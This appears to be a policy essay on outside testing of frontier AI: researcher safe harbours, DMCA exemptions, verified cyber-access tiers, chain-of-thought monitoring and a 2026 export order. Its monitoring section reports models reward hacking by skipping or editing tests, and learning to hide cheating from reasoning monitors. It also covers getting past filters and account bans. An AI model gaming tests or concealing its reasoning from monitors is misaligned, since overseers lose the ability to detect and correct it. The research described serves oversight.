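An attacker who is about to lose an account has a reason to claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection from a ban depends on what people do, whatever they call themselves. Someone who uses a model's answer to break into a hospital, or who never reports the flaw, has broken the rules and loses the protection.

This is a good answer for the legal promise, because a criminal using a false name gains almost nothing from it. Such a person is not very worried about a civil lawsuit and is unlikely to send the company a report and wait 90 days.

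The reply is less convincing for account bans, because they do slow attackers down. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who loses the account after five attempts has about a 5% chance of success. With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99%. The company may later find out that the "researcher" was an impostor, but the attacker will already have the answer, and it could be far too late to stop them from using it to build a biological weapon.

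The eight promises don't require a company to switch off its filters, so an impostor gets more attempts to get past them but not an unfiltered model. Longpre and colleagues also suggest two ways to vet testers.

Under the first arrangement, companies let universities, government bodies or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation gets its own access keys and is responsible for misuse traced to them. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The company doesn't have to vet every student itself, but according to the proposal, the arrangement fails if the company accepts only a few partners or leaves out organisations that criticise it.

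The second way is to review suspensions afterwards. The company publishes its criteria, answers appeals within a fixed time and gives reasons, ideally with independent reviewers. Suspending first stops an impostor immediately, but it also stops a genuine researcher until somebody reviews the appeal.

A developer could let a registered researcher continue while staff look into a warning, but pause an unregistered account until the review is over. It could make an exception for the most dangerous subjects, such as pathogens, and pause registered researchers too, because that work needs stricter checks than testing for racist answers.

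### The copyright barrier

One of the promises concerns Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. The section already protected security research, but a test for bias or sexual images is not clearly security research.

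In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of legal protections. The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. Shira Perlmutter, head of the Office, attributed the researchers' difficulties to "third-party control of online platforms", not to Section 1201, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to address them. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research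 Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The reasoning helped researchers even though they lost. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, written by people who had taken part in the campaign, lists three things that the Office concluded do not violate Section 1201 by themselves:

- using prompts that get past a model's protections
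- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests

Researchers who receive a legal threat over one of these can point to the Office's view. They still risk a claim for breaking encryption in research unrelated to security, or a claim under the separate anti-hacking law. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under that law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

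Perlmutter's reasoning also shows that the exemption could have done little about bans. Opening a second account may not violate Section 1201, but the company can close that account too. The exemption would have removed one ground for a lawsuit but would not have restored anyone's access.

The next round is under way. On 28 October 2026, the Office grouped the new requests into ten classes, with first comments due on 7 December (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Opponents have until 22 February 2027 to respond. Any exemption for AI research from this round would probably not apply before October 2027.

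### How verified access works

While those questions remained open, developers built schemes for security professionals. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. By August, it was planning to widen its Cyber Verification Program (CVP), according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The programme has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers.

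| Scheme and tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What stays barred | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Malware analysis; finding and confirming weaknesses; responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests and developing exploits | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations with a specialist testing team; up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests; offensive tools; exploits | Tests of critical infrastructure and the most severe techniques | Anthropic |
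| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | Those tests and techniques | Activities forbidden in every tier | Anthropic, with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on an eligible paid plan | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work | Specialised cyber models; in most cases, fewer refusals on the newest models | OpenAI |
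| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models | Unauthorised targets; GPT-6 Cyber without a separate approval | OpenAI |

Every CVP tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, so security researchers apply for that model through the same programme. Approval changes only the cybersecurity filters, so it doesn't help a biologist whose questions are blocked. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

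Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also requires them to have a physical security key. Both companies expect organisations to give access only to particular staff, and neither lets approved users pass it on to customers without separate permission.

The tier names are a poor guide to how much a tester can do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests for advanced work such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue had removed the filter, but Sol still refused because of its own training. The test deliberately used difficult requests, so Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work. But an independent researcher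 who wants to study exploits needs Red and cannot apply for it.

By late November, OpenAI was applying its standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue users. Anthropic was more permissive, since an individual with Defense Access could use Mythos 5.2.

Verification can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter by a security researcher, describes how Claude blocked the researcher's work one morning and Anthropic approved access the same afternoon. This was under the earlier CVP, which had a single tier, and one case doesn't show how long approval usually takes. But quick approval helps a defender who needs to analyse malware that day more than a promise not to sue would.

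### What verified access leaves out

These schemes mostly admit people who want to use a model to test other systems, and do much less for people who want to test the model itself. A researcher checking whether Claude refuses a criminal may have to pose as one, but every CVP tier bars requests that state a malicious intent. A verified account also has different filters from an ordinary customer's, so researchers can't use it to measure how well the public's filters work. To test those filters, a researcher needs an ordinary account and some assurance of keeping it after repeated blocks, which a safe harbour offers.

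Verified access does limit misuse better. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. If the checks catch 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate applicants, 10 attackers get in, along with 9,405 legitimate users. Attackers make up 1% of applicants but only about 0.1% of those admitted. But the checks also refuse 495 legitimate people, who make up about 85% of all refusals. Even fairly accurate checks therefore leave many people with good reason to appeal.

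Some groups are likely to face more refusals than others. Anthropic describes the evidence that four kinds of applicant need for Red Team Access: in-house testing teams, security firms, smaller testing firms and government teams. Individuals cannot apply for this tier. A university laboratory can apply as an organisation, but it may struggle to fit any of these four categories.

Access can also depend on location. OpenAI says Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, an applicant in Saudi Arabia described about ten failed attempts to verify an identity document, although OpenAI lists the country as supported. Anthropic wrote in October that it considers the law where an organisation operates, the risk that someone could compel access, and whether the organisation's customers are mainly military, intelligence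 or police bodies. These security concerns are reasonable, but they could exclude a careful researcher because of their government's decisions.

The conflict of interest is most obvious when companies decide whether to admit their critics. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Those decisions also affect people who could use the tools to embarrass the companies. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances. This does not prove favouritism, and the terms of the new schemes do not list criticism as a reason for refusal. But when a company refuses someone without an explanation, neither that person nor the public can tell whether favouritism or the person's criticism played a part.

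OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. The company admitted that it had removed Daybreak Blue access from some accounts because of a technical error. It apologised but told those users to apply again, with no guarantee that they would regain access. Under the 2024 proposal, a company would restore a researcher's account after such a mistake.

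A safe harbour commits the company to help a researcher whom someone else sues, whereas OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Cyber* requires organisations to cover the company's costs if they break the programme's terms and a third party makes a claim. OpenAI can also suspend them without a refund at its "sole discretion". A company can fairly ask users of a dangerous tool to accept responsibility for misusing it, but these terms will not reassure a small laboratory that fears a dispute over what counts as misuse.

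A developer should therefore use verified access to decide who gets abilities that are too dangerous for general release, and a safe harbour to protect people who test what everyone can already use. If it offered verified access instead of a safe harbour, the people testing public systems, who include most journalists and many academics, would have no protection.

### One application, from request to appeal

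Suppose four security researchers at a Brazilian university want to measure how well Claude Mythos 5.2 writes exploits for hospital software. They will test their own copy of the software in a closed laboratory and report any new flaws to its maker. Because they need to develop exploits, they apply for Red Team Access.

Their administrator submits the university's registration details, an identity document and a description of the project. The group adds its published research and proof of the university's security programme, such as a recognised certificate. It also has to confirm that everyone uses phishing-resistant login, that the university controls the computers, and that team members have passed background checks. Two of the researchers are students who use their own laptops, so the university has to provide computers before the group can apply. Nobody can edit the application after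 submitting it.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. The group gets Defense Access first and can start confirming known weaknesses. If Anthropic approves Red Team Access, the administrator assigns it to a separate workspace containing only the named researchers. Anthropic keeps data from their requests by default, so the researchers should arrange an exemption before including private test questions.

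If Anthropic refuses the higher tier, the group can keep its Defense Access and apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. If each review takes two weeks, the group will wait five weeks in total for a second decision from the same company. Anthropic's help page lists reapplying as the remedy and does not describe an appeal to anyone else.

A fairer process would start with a short explanation, such as "we could not confirm the background checks". The company should give enough detail for an honest applicant to correct a mistake, but it need not reveal every check, because that would help impostors prepare. If the group disagrees, it could appeal to a panel of outside security researchers who have no financial tie to the company and agree to keep the file confidential. The panel could have ten working days to uphold the refusal, approve the project or approve a smaller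 version, perhaps limited to flaws that the software's maker has already fixed.

The company would need the right to pause access immediately if it saw signs of an attack. During a dispute over exploits, the researchers would keep their ordinary accounts so that the rest of the laboratory's work could continue. If the panel later found that the researchers had followed the rules, the company would restore their access and any saved work. The company would also publish each year how many applicants it refused and how many won on appeal, with separate figures for individuals, universities and applicants outside the United States.

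## Deciding what to do with a model's written reasoning

Even testers with a secure account often cannot read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is some of the best evidence about the model. This text can run to thousands of words and includes plans, abandoned attempts and remarks about the task that do not appear in the final answer.

Developers must decide whether to hide a model's written reasoning from users, mainly to stop competitors from training on it, and whether to penalise the model during training for reasoning that looks bad. The penalty can do more lasting damage to oversight than hiding the text, because hidden text still exists and the company can show it to a tester later.

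### What the reasoning adds

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes OpenAI's training of its most advanced model of the time on programming tasks. The model found two ways to pass the tests without writing working code. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip the tests.

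The researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, to monitor for cheating. One version of the monitor saw only the trained model's actions and final answers, while the other also saw its written reasoning. A simple text search could find both tricks afterwards, so the researchers knew how many cases each version had missed.

| | Actions and answers only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
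| Caught: skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Caught: both tricks together | 60% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that were one of these tricks | 81% | 77% |

Out of 100 cases, the monitor missed 40 without the reasoning and 5 with it. With the reasoning, it also raised about 28 other alarms instead of 14, though some of those were probably real cheating of another kind. The result is somewhat less impressive than it looks because these tricks were simple and very common, and OpenAI's staff noticed one of them at about the same time as the monitor detected it.

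OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) extended the comparison to 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some evaluations changed one thing about a task and checked whether a monitor could tell why the model's answer had changed. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions and checked whether the monitor could identify the one the model had used. The rest had outcomes that a program could measure, such as whether the model cheated. Reading the reasoning worked substantially better than reading actions and answers in almost every setting, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The monitor did very badly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

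There is a technical reason to expect some of this. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each token. On a hard enough task, the model therefore has to do some of its working in the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their working even though they could do the task without it.

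Even on a hard task, a model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned of such gaps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, although the study involved no monitor. A written plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate, but reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is therefore much weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

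The technical reason is also becoming less reassuring. Britain's AISI tests how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about six minutes at most. In the technical report behind those results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

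### Whether to hide it from users

The developers' main argument for hiding a model's reasoning is that doing so makes distillation harder. The reasoning shows competitors the steps that led to an answer. They can train a new model on those steps, and the copy may have none of the original's safeguards. Baker and colleagues thought that showing users only summaries would probably reduce this risk, but they did not measure by how much. Competitors can still train on the final answers when the reasoning is hidden.

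Hiding the reasoning from users can also protect its value as evidence. Suppose a user asks how to make a dangerous chemical. The model might write down part of the method before concluding that it should refuse. If users could read that, the company would have strong legal and commercial reasons to train the reasoning to look safe, which could make it useless for finding misbehaviour. Because of this problem, Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether to show reasoning to users.

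The pressure to tidy up a model's reasoning is a good reason to keep the full text from the public, but a weak reason to keep it from outside testers. A few researchers reading it under a confidentiality agreement put far less of that pressure on a company than millions of users would.

AI companies have moved towards hiding their models' reasoning from users. In early 2025, anyone could read the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A user complained on Google's developer forum that Gemini's detailed reasoning had vanished from AI Studio, the company's site for trying out its models, and the thread, *Massive Regression*, drew more than 100 comments. In late 2026, the leading closed models generally give ordinary users a summary of their reasoning or nothing, while anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, can read everything it writes.

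When companies withhold their models' full reasoning, outside researchers can no longer compare the newest models. In December 2025, OpenAI compared its own models with three from other companies that provided full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already old, and two from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. If OpenAI could not include its main rivals' latest models, a university laboratory is unlikely to do better. Researchers also lose a way of checking their own tests, since they can see from the reasoning that a model failed because the test software was broken, or that it behaved well after recognising a test.

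The evaluators known to have read the full text under agreement are mainly the British and American institutes, and they did so for only a few projects. At the end of 2025, most others were presumably working from summaries or answers alone, although the EU's code of practice and the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose include written reasoning.

### Whether to penalise it in training

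Penalising a model for writing about cheating sounds sensible, but the penalty applies to the writing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, and that a monitor deducts 1 point whenever it finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning. On a hard task, honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. The average rewards are then:

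- honest attempt: 0.2
- cheating, with the plan in the reasoning: 1 − 1 = 0
- cheating, without the plan in the reasoning: 1

The penalty has made honest work earn more reward than open cheating, as intended. But silent cheating still earns the most, so if the model ever does it, training will make it more common.

Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced model. The model was able to edit the tests it was supposed to pass but was told not to, and they counted how often it did so anyway. Without a penalty, it cheated more and more as training went on, and by halfway through, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case. With the penalty, the model cheated less and produced more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

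Early in training, the penalty helped without increasing the cheating. The researchers could see when this benefit ended only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect cheating. On most real tasks, a developer has no such program and would see only that the monitor had stopped raising alarms, which would not show when to stop. The experiment also made hiding fairly easy, because the monitor could not see the model's actions. Someone who read the code could have spotted a test rewritten to pass every time.

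Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and no production model came out of it. The 61% refers to how often words associated with cheating appeared. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%.

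These figures make it possible to estimate what happened to the shortcuts themselves. Suppose there were 100 at the start, of which 11 were silent and 89 mentioned. If the total rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end:

silent: 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

mentioned: 126 × 0.636 ≈ 80

On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. Someone who saw only the 61% fall in suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved, when it had grown. The estimate is rough because the 26% measures signs of shortcuts, which may not rise in proportion to actual shortcuts.

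The accidental run is useful evidence because nobody designed it to produce this result. It shows that the effect can occur in ordinary training, and at a different company from the one that first reported it. Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall in discussion.

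The penalty probably does not explain the rise in shortcuts, or at least nobody can tell from these figures, because cheating also increased in OpenAI's experiment when there was no penalty. One small run and one comparison cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model, or whether a milder penalty would be harmless. The damage was also partial, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

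Other kinds of training can have similar effects. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites studies in which penalties on particular phrases led models to disguise their reasoning, and in which models learned to leave misbehaviour out of their reasoning after training only on documents that described a monitor. Even a penalty for long reasoning, which a company might add to save money, can leave less for a monitor to read. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes a way to judge such rewards in advance. They are dangerous when the reward for the text conflicts with the reward for the task, so that the model can score well on both only by omitting or shortening reasoning it needs. Otherwise, the reasoning should stay readable.

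Developers who find cheating can instead repair the task that allowed it, as OpenAI did with the first two tricks. Such repairs may still favour tricks that the monitor misses, but Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this. Developers can also use the monitor to block bad answers without training the model on its results. When the researchers tried this on a model that had learned to cheat, the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts at a task. This made the model less useful, but it also made the problem obvious to the developer.

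A newer idea is to reward reasoning for being informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning *R* reduces uncertainty about the output *Y*:

I(*R*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *R*)

Here H is uncertainty, measured in bits. If a model cheats half the time and its reasoning gives no clue when, the reasoning provides 0 bits of information about cheating. If the reasoning always shows whether the model cheated, it provides 1 bit. The method needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one. It improved monitoring in three test models after other training had made their reasoning harder to monitor. That is promising, but a developer would need to see it work on a leading model before relying on it to repair the damage from a penalty.

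### Who follows the 2025 recommendations

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored, publish the results in system cards, and use those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI.

OpenAI has published the most about its tests. Besides the 13 evaluations, it built more than 13,000 tasks to test whether a model can control its own reasoning. Each task combines an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it all in lower case. A model that cannot follow such instructions will probably also find it hard to keep a plan out of its written reasoning. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, 13 models followed the instructions between 0.1%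 and 15.4% of the time.

The company promised to report both kinds of result in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject in their system cards. The industry has also accepted the idea in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish such results "as appropriate", which leaves each company a lot of discretion. A discussion in a system card is also less useful than a score on a shared test, because readers cannot use it to compare two companies' models.

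Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company uses the results in its decisions. Astra's launch in September 2026 was the clearest test so far. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed press reports that the model used "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. Korbak and colleagues had identified new designs of this kind as a threat to monitoring and suggested that developers consider whether to proceed with them and explain the decision in the system card.

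TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed to solve hard mathematics problems without writing out its working. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 paper, replied that he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability "kicked off by confused reporting". OpenAI had not confirmed reports that it deliberately limited how much of the model's reasoning was visible in order to improve its abilities, but it acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

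OpenAI reported a decline and released the model anyway. The 2025 paper allows this, since it recommends that developers weigh monitorability against other considerations, but readers cannot tell how much weight OpenAI gave it. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, whereas OpenAI's earlier study had found that control fell during one such training run. Developers therefore need to measure each new model, because a reassuring result from the last one may not hold.

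There is more agreement against penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has committed to not training directly on the reasoning of its leading models. Google cited its accidental run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes there. The Frontier Model Forum's brief advises companies, all else being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". But Korbak and colleagues thought a small loss of monitorability could be worth accepting if training on the reasoning made a model much safer. A company that makes this exception should publish evidence that the model is safer, and that evidence should not come from a monitor that reads the reasoning.

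### Full text, audited summaries or scores

A developer that hides the reasoning can still give outsiders some of its value.

| Option | What outsiders can check | Main risk to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text for vetted testers | Individual cases, flaws in tests, deliberate underperformance | A leak that competitors could train on | Few people have access |
| Summaries, with audits of their accuracy | Roughly how the model reached each answer | Some help with distillation | A summary may omit the one remark that matters |
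| Published monitorability scores | Whether models are getting harder to monitor | Very little | Nobody can use a score to investigate a particular case |

Full text is the best option for testers who have to decide whether a model is dangerous. They can read it on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface, without taking a copy away. Their agreement with the developer should let them quote short passages, because otherwise they could report a worrying plan but not show the evidence.

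Summaries reach far more people, but an accurate summary can still be useless. In one case that Baker and colleagues describe, the model wrote that it could "fudge" a task by making a checking function always return true. The summary "The model considered several ways to pass the tests" would be accurate, but readers would learn nothing about the cheating from it.

The March 2025 figures give a sense of how much this matters. Without the reasoning, the monitor caught 60 of 100 cases, and the full text added 35. If a summary keeps the telling remark with probability *s*, someone who reads the summaries and the actions might catch

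60 + 35*s*

With *s* at 50%, that is about 78 cases, and with *s* at 90%, about 92. An auditor can estimate *s* by comparing summaries with the full text. Most of the conversations the auditor checks should be ones where a monitor has already flagged the reasoning. If only one conversation in 1,000 contains anything suspicious, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. The auditor should also add some random conversations, because the monitor will have missed some cases. Companies should also avoid training on users' ratings of answers shown with a summary, since doing so could reward reasoning that merely produces attractive summaries.

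Publishing scores is the easiest option, and every developer could do it. One of OpenAI's measures multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 95% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86. This is better than publishing only the share caught, because a company could raise that to 100% by flagging every conversation, which would score zero on OpenAI's measure.

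But a score covers only what the test measures. Cheng noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that readable reasoning can be of little use to a monitor. In a study of security weaknesses, a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than one that always guessed the most common result. Li, Ma and colleagues want developers to report separately whether the text is visible, whether it reflects the model's internal computation, and whether a monitor can use it to detect the behaviour it is looking for.

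A developer can combine all three options. Vetted testers who see the full text can recalculate a sample of the published scores and check the summaries, which makes both more trustworthy. The developer should publish the scores for each type of misbehaviour, with the name of the monitor and the amount of reasoning allowed, and repeat the same tests on every new model. If the scores fall, the developer can sometimes switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer. In OpenAI's tests, the smaller model was nearly as capable and easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power.

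## Writing government restrictions that leave room for testing

Even a developer that sets up its filters and accounts well can lose its outside testers if a government restricts the model by law. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched off both models for all its customers.

### The order of 12 June

The dispute began when Amazon's researchers found that Fable 5 would point out software weaknesses if a user phrased the request a certain way. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called senior officials about the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote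 that the White House had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatening civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

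Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but applying one to a model that people use over the internet was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. If a login counts as an export, a foreign evaluator could need a licence to test a model even without access to its weights. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

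On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and he let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it too. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It also opened a programme for security researchers to report ways to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity filters.

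### Who could still test the models

Under the order, foreign testers needed a licence whatever Anthropic did. The shutdown also cut off American testers, although the company could lawfully have kept the models on for those whose nationality it had checked.

| Testers | What sources document | What follows from the order's wording |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US government institute | Tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards | Its American staff needed no licence |
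| Red teams at the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Reportedly lost Mythos 5 | The order did not bar them |
| Britain's AISI | No clear public record of whether it kept access | It needed a licence |
| EU officials | Lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it | They needed a licence |
| Independent US evaluators | Lost ordinary access to Fable 5 with all other customers | Only their foreign staff needed a licence |
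| Anthropic's foreign staff | Regained permission to use Mythos 5 on 26 June | They could not use Fable 5 until 30 June |

The NSA's red teams, which try to break into the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, seem to have lost access to Mythos almost by accident. They had used the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for selected organisations, according to an official cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), and they lost access when the scheme did.

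The evidence that AISI lost access is weaker. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the clampdown as restricting access for non-US safety institutes, but does not name AISI. AISI's blog lists an engineering guide on 18 June and a joint statement with Germany on 30 June, but no post about its access. Britain asked for an exemption for its nationals and companies, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Chatham House reports that every organisation on the 26 June list was American, so AISI was not on it. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, so any gap in its access had ended by then.

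The shutdown also made it hard for anyone independent to check the reason for the order. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but the government considered the finding serious enough to justify a worldwide ban. An outside laboratory would have had to compare Fable 5 with the other models to settle this, and Fable 5 was offline. The only outside tester that Anthropic named as having tried the new filter was CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order.

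Anthropic's internal checking probably suffered too, because the company had to repair Fable 5's filter during the weeks when the order barred its foreign employees from using Fable 5. The number of those employees who would have worked on the repair is not public.

### The case for speed and breadth

The government had good reasons to act quickly. Once someone shares a way past a filter, anyone with an account can try it within minutes. On 12 June, officials could not be sure how much Amazon's method could bypass. Xander Davies of AISI had written three days earlier that the institute's testers had got malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack.

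Officials also said they had tried persuasion first. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The controls were reportedly the fastest way to block the product.

The argument for a broad restriction is that access allowed in one country can be diverted to users elsewhere. Lutnick warned in the letter that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. A general exemption for Britain could have let someone working for military intelligence in one of those countries gain access through a stolen British account or a company registered in London. An official told the New York Post that exempting even a close ally would be "completely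 illogical", in a story reposted as Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

These are better arguments for cutting off ordinary users than for cutting off evaluators. A government institute with a few known staff is much easier to check than a whole country's businesses. Lutnick's second letter also showed that the department could exempt named organisations, including their foreign employees, within two weeks.

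The evidence behind the order looked weaker after Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but officials had little outside advice to weigh against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

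In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to stop an unsafe release, but asked for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Such a process can still be fast if the ban starts before the review.

### When the test itself is a crime

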